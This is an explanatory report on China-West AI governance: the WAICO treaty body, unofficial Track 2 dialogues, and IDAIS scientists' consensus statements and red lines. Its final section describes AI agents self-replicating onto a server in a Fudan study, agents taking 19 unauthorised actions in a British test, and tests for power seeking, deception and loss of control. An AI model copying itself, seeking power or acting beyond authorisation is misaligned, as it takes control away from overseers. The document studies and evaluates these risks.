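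- AI must always remain under human control, and countries should set up systems for risk warnings and emergencies.
- Advances in frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport. Leading companies should develop models "with prudence", build in guardrails and release frontier models safely.
- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and people must be able to trace what they do.
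- Countries should prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and create global mechanisms for managing crises.

This is much closer to Western concerns than anything in the Initiative. By the summer of 2026 both China and Western governments were publicly naming attacks on infrastructure and the behaviour of autonomous agents as frontier dangers, so they had reached level one on more risks than in 2023. But the statement doesn't mention biological weapons, and "systemic risks" is milder than Bletchley's "catastrophic harm".

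It is only a chair's statement, like Britain's summary from Bletchley, so the more than 100 countries and organisations at the conference did not necessarily accept it. In the plea for prudence, China asks "global leading AI enterprises" to restrain themselves, and in July 2026 most of the strongest models were American. China could make this appeal without promising to delay the release of any Chinese model.

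### An international organisation in Shanghai

The day before the conference opened, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li had proposed the body the previous July, but it did not win formal approval at that year's conference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present.

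Unlike everything else China has joined on AI since Bletchley, WAICO is founded on a treaty, which places legal duties on the states that ratify it. But no Western power is among the founders, so these duties don't bring China and the West any closer.

#### Members

*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, lists all the founders. Its regional totals match those in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

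| Region | Signatories on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman later put the number of founding members at 38.

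*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a commentary in The Business Times that autumn, noted that no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined. India, which hosted the previous summit, is not on the list either. Thailand was not among the original signatories, though its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. China has since invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, citing sources in the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The EU had meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains.

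#### Purposes and powers

Magliveras has summarised the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI centred on people and available to everyone;
- to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI;
- to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not;
- to deal with the risks of AI together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems.

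Only the last is about safety. The agreement also lists six functions, which include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training, joint research and support for open-source software. None of the six is specifically about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Safety work would fit best under the function of aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, since a standard could require a developer to test a model. WAICO deals only with civilian AI.

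The organisation has a Secretariat and a Council on which every member sits. The Council tries to decide by consensus. Failing that, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough if all 26 voted. China has no formal veto under these rules, but it has the advantages of being the host and has promoted the organisation from the start.

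According to Magliveras, WAICO has no power to inspect an AI company, demand test results or punish a member. A scholar writing on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog had earlier proposed a much stronger WAICO that would harmonise safety standards and monitor countries' compliance, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding principles one day, and that the UN would find it difficult to ignore them.

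Members contribute on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. This could allow a Chinese technology firm to fund training that also introduces foreign officials to its products.

#### Getting started

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras worries that with so few members WAICO could become more or less bilateral, since two countries would be enough for a quorum. La Verità reported that China ratified first. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, the Russian government accepted the agreement in November 2026, and its foreign ministry had to notify Beijing, the depositary. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and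 Russia's own decree, so it may have confused the two.

Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first WAICO summit in Beijing. The meeting's legal status is unclear, but the Iranian speeches suggest what some members want. One official called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China had used in its Initiative. He also condemned military uses of AI by the United States and Israel, although WAICO's mandate is civilian. His colleagues proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other members liked the idea.

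### Does it compete with safety cooperation?

Observers disagree about whether WAICO belongs to the UN system or competes with it. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a journalist asked how WAICO relates to the UN's work on AI, and Lin replied that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, called WAICO a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Both views are partly right, since WAICO is legally independent but its agreement calls for convergence with the UN's work.

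Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as part of a strategy of building parallel institutions. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, he argues that such bodies can be influential without replacing existing ones. They can train officials and set standards until Chinese practice looks like the international norm, and their members can then promote it elsewhere. His main concerns are human rights and free expression.

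American critics worry about the effect on markets. Two months before the signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's regulatory standards would help Chinese companies export their models and would raise American companies' costs. Some Chinese analysts also describe a contest between WAICO's open-source, development-minded path and an American one centred on export controls, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a summary of Chinese analysis. At the conference, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times took as a rebuke to Washington.

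These are good reasons to expect competition over standards, sales and votes at the UN, but weaker evidence that WAICO harms cooperation on frontier safety. China was already outside the network of safety institutes, so WAICO did not take it away from joint testing. No country is known to have left the network for WAICO, and Kenya belongs to both. China also continued to work outside WAICO after July. On 2 September 2026 it joined the United States and other G20 members in a consensus statement on emerging technologies. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO.

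The competition could still do harm later. If WAICO adopted safety tests that ignored dangerous capabilities, a developer could pass them and claim international approval for a model that a Western institute would consider unsafe. Two sets of standards would also make it harder for either side to verify what the other had done. Kapoor and Saad, writing from India, fear rival AI blocs and note the dilemma for countries wary of depending on foreign technology.

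### Does it bring in countries the summits left out?

Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. Asia Times similarly argued that countries used to following other countries' AI rules should accept an invitation to help write them, even one that Beijing has shaped to suit itself.

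The membership lists support this up to a point. Of the 29 original signatories, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had been at Bletchley, and none of the eight that joined at the end of July had. WAICO therefore includes many countries that Western governments had left out of the first summit. But about a third of the 29 signed the Paris statement, and the New Delhi summit drew a much larger group. All 29 can also attend the UN's Global Dialogue. By 2026, few of them needed WAICO just to take part in international discussions of AI.

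WAICO may offer them resources. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, therefore sees WAICO mostly as a way to bring together help that China was already giving country by country. She thinks members may absorb Chinese standards more from the models and infrastructure they use than from anything WAICO publishes.

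Before the launch, Basu noted that developing countries had used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider vision. The signatures of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa suggest that its appeal has grown. They don't show that those governments share China's views on information control, since a country can join for the training and keep buying American chips.

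The claim about inclusion is the better supported of the two, but these countries have mainly joined a programme for access to technology. None of the 37 members other than China builds frontier models, so a safety promise from them would do little to restrain the most dangerous systems. They matter more as users, because many of them are likely to run Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. WAICO could make such models safer if members demanded stricter tests before their ministries adopted them, although the agreement does not oblige members to do so. The Western network, which does not include China, has little power to achieve the same.

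## Unofficial policy dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, 2019 to 2026

Chinese and American experts began meeting to discuss AI and security four years before the Bletchley summit. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's CISS opened a Track 2 dialogue that has continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president. Other unofficial dialogues cover military AI, trade or technology in general, and a few concentrate on frontier AI. None can commit a government. They affect policy only if participants learn something they could not have read in published documents and someone in power later acts on it.

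### How a dialogue works

Usually an institution in each country convenes the dialogue and chooses its own delegation. Foundations often pay for the talks. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded those between Brookings and Tsinghua, according to the Brookings article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), by participants Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl. Private funding means that neither government can stop the talks by cutting a budget. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met in neutral countries, so neither has to visit the other's.

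*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A Chinese scientist could then admit that a safety rule at home was not working without a newspaper attributing the remark to her. The guide also suggests that organisers consider keeping some or all participants' names secret, though outsiders may then take the meeting less seriously.

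In their guide, Guest and colleagues want participants to investigate questions together rather than negotiate. A facilitator can point out when two people are talking past each other, or split a deadlocked meeting into small groups. They also favour a public readout if the participants are willing. A developer may skip a safety measure because it expects its foreign rivals to skip it too, and a readout showing that experts in both countries are worried might weaken that expectation.

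Much of the work at these meetings is on definitions, case studies and simulations. In a simulation, each delegation might have to decide how to respond when the other side's unmanned ship behaves strangely near its coast. China-US Focus called such exercises especially valuable and expected the best talks on military AI to be unofficial ones about "practice rather than principles". Two delegations can agree that humans should stay in control without noticing that they mean different things by it, but they are more likely to notice when they have to say who would give which order.

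The results reach American officials mainly through personal contacts. Kahl is a former under secretary of defense, and Hass used to handle China policy at the White House. R. David Edelman, another participant who has worked in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. Governments can then adopt or drop an idea while keeping "total deniability" about where it came from.

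Deniability also hides the evidence of the experts' influence. A government that takes up a proposal has no reason to say so.

A former diplomat or government adviser in the Chinese delegation can report back directly. It is harder to find out what happens next. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan mapped the Chinese bodies that deal with AI and suggested which ones Americans should approach on which subjects. But he warned that the internal politics are very hard for outsiders to understand and that parts of his account were informed speculation.

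### Why Chinese participants are often close to the state

Several leading Chinese experts on AI safety have ties to the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither holds a post that would make a meeting official, but both can contact people who hold such posts.

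Part of the explanation is who employs Chinese experts. Most leading Chinese universities are public, and Guest and colleagues think the Chinese government probably exerts more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does. They could think of no real American equivalent to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with money from the central government and the city of Beijing. A delegation that includes China's best AI researchers will therefore include people who depend on the state for their jobs or grants.

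A similar imbalance existed at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Guest and colleagues would not exclude Chinese experts over their closeness to government, though they expect it to limit what some can say and to affect how foreigners interpret their statements.

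When Western researchers cannot tell whether a Chinese expert speaks for himself or for the state, it affects which joint projects they consider feasible, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by recent graduate Yaqi Li on the University of California blog China Focus.

The uncertainty can also be useful, because when Chinese participants say something new, their government may be reconsidering its position, or at least allowing them to discuss the subject. Edelman said he had now heard from Beijing that AI was developing too fast for the government to keep up, which he considered an important admission.

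The American delegations are not fully independent either. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described influential experts from both countries as having close government ties. But many of the Americans are former officials, who may have few contacts left in the administration after an election.

### How many dialogues there are

The best published count comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that built a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published on the day of the Geneva government talks, reports that eight dialogues focused on AI had taken place since 2022, only two of which concentrated on frontier AI safety and governance.

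Concordia estimates that China and the United States alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects, so at most about one in five focused on AI, and perhaps one in twenty on the most capable AI systems. Concordia also found that participants were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists and company representatives. There were few specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity, who would be needed to judge whether a model could really help someone make a pathogen.

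The count treats a series of meetings as one dialogue, so a series of a dozen meetings counts the same as a series of two. It leaves out broader dialogues in which AI is only one of many topics. Like any such list, it will also tend to miss meetings that the organisers keep secret.

The figures are also old. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that the number of Track 2 dialogues has risen since the Bletchley summit, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia released a new edition of its report in July 2026. The 2024 count describes the field when American and Chinese officials first met to discuss advanced AI. At that time, only two unofficial channels between China and the West specialised in the subject.

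### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

This dialogue has the longest public record. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That is about two a year. China Focus reports that the delegations total nearly 40 experts. A speaker at a Brookings event (2025) said the convenors had kept the teams fairly stable and moved the talks online during the pandemic.

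The dialogue covers AI in national security, including military systems. This overlaps with frontier AI where a general-purpose model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Edelman said both countries were worried about such tools reaching terrorists and other non-state groups. But the dialogue was set up mainly to discuss problems like those raised by a target-recognition program on a drone, which differ from those raised by a model that evades its developer's control.

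The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary. Early in the talks, participants realised that without agreed terms they could not tell precisely what the other side thought. They published the first instalment on 30 August 2024. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), they added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the delegations exchanged 20 terms related to AI risk at the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, and that each then defined nine of them. Ten new terms in 17 months is slow for a technology that changes within months, although the glossary was never the only item on the agenda.

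The result consists of two parallel glossaries, one written by American experts and the other by Chinese experts, although China Daily reported that Kahl called it a shared glossary. The two sides did not have to agree on a single definition of each term, and readers can compare the two and see where they differ. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

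The glossary is not an agreed text, but this kind of work should come before one. A similar exercise might have helped the French and Chinese presidents before they both endorsed *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

The participants have also written for the public. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson introduced papers by members of both delegations. In June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI, CISS published a report on how the two countries develop and govern the technology. In September, it published an article in which Xiao Qian urged both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose. These publications are probably the easiest way for officials outside the participants' circle to find their ideas.

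#### Did it help the government talks?

Hass and Kahl published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* with Brookings five weeks before the 2024 meeting in Geneva. The paper advised the two governments to begin official work with AI in military systems and to let the unofficial dialogue continue alongside it, in order to find subjects suitable for governments. A contributor to China-US Focus thought the earlier unofficial talks had already laid "an important foundation" for the official ones.

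That claim needs qualifying, given what happened in Geneva. No defence ministry took part, so the delegations could hardly follow the advice about military systems. Two years later Hass himself called the official meeting "shambolic". He said it had been diplomatically unprepared and that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

Hass was criticising the officials, and his own dialogue was not responsible for their preparation. Still, it had been running for more than four years by then, and a good foundation should have provided an agreed agenda. The unofficial talks may have made it easier for the presidents to announce an official dialogue, but there is little sign that they shaped it.

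### Company staff in Geneva, 2023

Few people who build frontier models took part in the early dialogues. In January 2024, however, the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

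According to the newspaper's sources, the two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage more safety research. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the talks. The American companies met with Chinese academics, but the large Chinese developers did not take part.

The organisers released no joint text, and outsiders mostly have to rely on accounts from unnamed participants. The meetings show that frontier developers were willing to discuss safety with Chinese experts before Bletchley, when doing so carried some political risk in the United States. It is unknown whether any company acted differently as a result.

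A company employee can be a more useful participant than a former diplomat, because the company can adopt a test without waiting for a government. Two developers could reach level three by agreeing to run the same test before release, but Chinese developers would have had to take part in the dialogues.

### Other channels, 2024 to 2026

While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts were in Thailand for another round of an unofficial dialogue. DefenseScoop considered this round better planned and more detailed than the official meeting. Participants in unofficial talks can prepare and discuss issues more thoroughly because they don't have to produce a readout that defends their government's position on chips.

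The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy. Its eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, overlapping with the meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry attended. They reviewed what both governments had done in the past year, discussed semiconductors and other subjects, and issued the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

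A consensus document goes further than parallel glossaries because everyone accepts the same wording. Semiconductors were on the agenda, although Washington had refused to negotiate about them in Geneva. Private experts can discuss chip controls because they have no power to change them.

The Asia Society takes part in a broader Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The third round opened in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York. Its agenda included political trust, trade and cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese state broadcaster. The broadcaster listed Chinese government agencies and local authorities among the participants, but MLex named only one American organisation, the Asia Society. If no serving American officials attended,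 the Chinese side fitted the Track 1.5 description better than the American side did.

A smaller meeting on 10 March 2026 was more directly about frontier AI. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to an essay in China Focus, they compared how their countries regulate frontier AI and discussed international coordination. The essay calls the Forum American, though at least one of its researchers, Saad Siddiqui, says he is based in Britain. The Forum is best known for organising the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists.

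Britain also has a formal Track 1 dialogue on AI with China, which began in 2025. AI Safety in China suggested that it could become an important channel between China and the West while official US-China talks were stalled. A few days before the first meeting, the Chinese ambassador in London called for AI risk testing and international cooperation, but warned that "some in the UK" risked stretching the idea of national security too far. The warning repeated a complaint about restrictions that China had made to the Americans in Geneva.

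### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

The convenors' largest claim for these dialogues is that they laid the groundwork for the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima in November 2024. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists "agreements to emphasize the importance of maintaining human control over nuclear decisionmaking" among the dialogue's contributions, so the experts evidently agreed on the principle. Whether their agreement had any effect on the two presidents is still an open question.

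The dialogue could plausibly have played a part. Any influence would have been mainly on Beijing, because Washington had adopted the principle first. Chinese experts could have heard the American reasoning in private, concluded that it was not a trick to expose China's nuclear plans, and told the foreign ministry or the military. The leading figures at CISS included a former vice foreign minister, which would have made it easier to get such a message to officials.

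But American officials were already pressing the idea, so Beijing could have learned of it without the professors. China's reported resistance in 2024 also came more than four years after the unofficial dialogue started, so any agreement the experts had reached by then was not enough to prevent it.

Neither government credited an unofficial dialogue in its account of Lima. That is weak evidence against the claim, since deniability is one of the attractions of Track 2. Edelman's answer to Hass in July 2026 is stronger evidence. When Hass asked what he would say to people who are cynical about such talks, Edelman did not mention Lima and made the much more modest claim that the talks can explore ideas and inform officials.

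Better evidence of the dialogue's influence would include a paper from before November 2024 with wording close to the Lima sentence, which would show that the idea was already under discussion, or a memo from a Chinese participant to a ministry, which would show that it had reached the government. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of why Beijing changed its position. Without any of these, it is reasonable to believe that the dialogue made the principle more familiar in Beijing, but not that it produced the statement.

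Looser versions of the claim are common. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that joint statements from unofficial dialogues "have informed" later official negotiations, which could mean anything from an official reading a statement to a government copying it. The Oxford version of the study on dialogue topics also says the two countries agreed to limit how AI is integrated into nuclear control systems, although the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. Unofficial talks therefore cannot be credited with the broader agreement, because the governments did not make it.

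### What the two sides could usefully discuss

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find promising subjects for dialogue. The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and extracted 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI.

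The team left out international declarations and think-tank reports because it wanted to compare what governments tell their own regulators, which may differ from what they say at summits. Two members then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion. They rated agreement "strong" when most or all of the material matched, "moderate" when the two sides overlapped but also differed in important ways, and "weak" when the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the topic differently.

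| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
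| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on the least contentious subjects, such as reliability and telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot. Nobody favours unreliable systems, and a disclosure rule would not slow down a frontier developer. The overlap on dangerous capabilities is only moderate.

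Even that rating combines several different results. Both countries' documents mention chemical weapons and cyberattacks. But a Chinese state-linked institute classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography, while American documents focus on whether a model would give a would-be attacker more help than the internet already does. A model could pass a Chinese test for forbidden content and still fail an American test that tries to measure how much closer it brings someone to a weapon, or the reverse.

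The researchers found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of these risks in the United States. This difference may be a reason to hold a dialogue on loss of control rather than avoid the subject, because participants may learn little from an easy meeting on a topic where both sides already agree.

The sample has weaknesses. The American passages come largely from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the study appeared. The Chinese sample includes 13 company documents against three American ones, so a view common among Chinese firms could look like a national position. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involved interpretation, and they did not formally measure how consistently different readers classified the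 same passage. Siddiqui also works for an organisation that convenes dialogues, which gives him a professional interest in finding common ground, though the low ratings show that the team did not find it everywhere.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), by contrast, includes joint statements. It quotes the Bletchley Declaration alongside much stronger warnings from the scientists' dialogues, including one about "catastrophic or even existential risks". China's government accepted the Declaration, whereas the warnings from the dialogues show only that some prominent Chinese scientists share the worry.

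### Objections to the talks

Dialogue organisers choose the participants, and Guest and colleagues advise them to invite people who will engage constructively and are keen to improve AI safety. This is sensible if the aim is a productive meeting, but agreement among people chosen this way is weak evidence of opinion in either capital. According to China Focus, the Americans in these talks and the security specialists who advise Congress work in largely separate professional circles. The security specialists have more influence on policy towards China.

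Xu argued in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that the talks concentrate on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of safety because so many participants are foreign policy and military people. She wanted more scientists and company staff to take part, partly because they would make the discussion less political, and suggested joint research on algorithmic bias and deepfakes.

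More scientists would probably help, mainly because they can say whether a proposed test would work. Xu thought they would help because they would concentrate on technical questions and avoid alarmism about existential risk, but the scientists' own dialogue has produced the most alarming joint statements of all. Organisers could also invite a few sceptics from each country's security establishment, which would make the meetings less pleasant but any agreement more convincing.

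Security officials may worry more about what participants give away. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers. Experts might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful systems, or they might reveal how capable their own country's systems already are, perhaps just by mentioning which research a company is paying for.

The first danger is hard to avoid when experts discuss safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. This makes the model easier to steer and reduces some risks, but it also makes the model more useful, including to an army. An expert who explains how to do it well therefore helps others make models more useful as well as safer.

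Guest and Williams respond by listing safer subjects. Participants can compare regulations, discuss how companies should organise outside audits, or try to agree on red lines without describing how any model works internally. Among technical topics, they suggest methods that add little to a system's capabilities, such as ways to detect abnormal behaviour. They leave out the risk that participants will be spied on when they travel to meetings, which choosing a safer topic would not solve.

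Information also flows from China to the United States. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said that talking to China shows the United States where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She was defending the official talks, but her argument applies to unofficial ones too. Her argument is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because she also spoke of learning how to exploit those weaknesses.

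Guest and colleagues also warn that participants' peers at home may see them as consorting with an adversary, and that officials may resent what looks like private foreign policy. A badly run dialogue could therefore weaken the people in each country who care most about safety. To reduce this risk, the guide recommends inviting experts from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like an encounter between two rivals.

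The remaining objection is that the participants have no authority. Edelman accepts this but counts deniability as an advantage. A diplomat at official talks in Geneva could not order a safety test either. According to the Asia Society, no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether to release them, let alone for diplomacy to reduce the risks, and responsibility in China is similarly divided among ministries.

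But this defence also shows why governments so often fail to adopt good ideas from unofficial talks. If experts from both countries designed a common test for dangerous capabilities, they would have no obvious office in Washington or Beijing to send it to. China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. It proposes that NIST and TC260, the Chinese committee that writes standards for AI security, each appoint a liaison to the dialogues. TC260's standards guide the assessments that Chinese chatbots must pass before launch, so a definition the committee adopted could affect what developers have to test.

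## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on far more than their governments have, mostly at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Like other Track 2 texts, the statements commit only their signatories.

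| Meeting | Partners | Signatories from China include | Other signatories include | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | The same, with cyberattacks and deception |
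| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Yao, Zhang, Fu, Xue, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Loss of control and misuse of AI beyond human level |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Zhang, Fu, Xue, Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Bowman | Deception and loss of control |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups |

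### Ditchley: the first demands

Zeng had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023, but that statement was a single sentence and contained no specific proposals. The Ditchley group's statement was more specific. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the English and Chinese texts in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on the day before the Bletchley summit.

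The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

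These demands went well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, but the group did not set a capability threshold or name any red lines. The shutdown rule would be almost impossible to enforce for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English one. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese uses *jiang*, which normally means "will". In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their most advanced systems are safe, while in Chinese they "must", and the text refers to the regulator's approval. The translators may have been less careful than diplomats are, but the differences at least show that nobody softened the warning for Chinese readers.

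### The five Beijing red lines

The scientists met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the actions and abilities they wanted to rule out. It gives little detail on how to detect a violation, so most of the tests described here are ones that researchers have used since or could plausibly run.

The first red line is autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build another of similar ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". To test for copying, researchers can put an AI agent on an isolated server and see whether it gets a second copy running. Pan Xudong of Fudan University and his colleagues reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models had done this. But they had given the models suitable tools on a prepared computer, which made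 the task much easier than finding a server on the internet and staying hidden there. Self-improvement is harder to judge because developers already use AI to write code for its successors. If a company approved a fully automated training run but no human helped with it, the run would arguably cross the line.

The second, power seeking, covers actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. An evaluator could search an agent's logs for passwords, money or computing power that it acquired but did not need. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a British government test of this general kind, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. However, not every unauthorised action is an attempt to gain power, and evaluators must largely decide for themselves what counts as "unduly".

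The third red line forbids systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers usually test for such help by giving one group of volunteers the AI system and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they do on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The researchers still have to decide how large a difference is "substantial", because the scientists in Beijing gave no figure.

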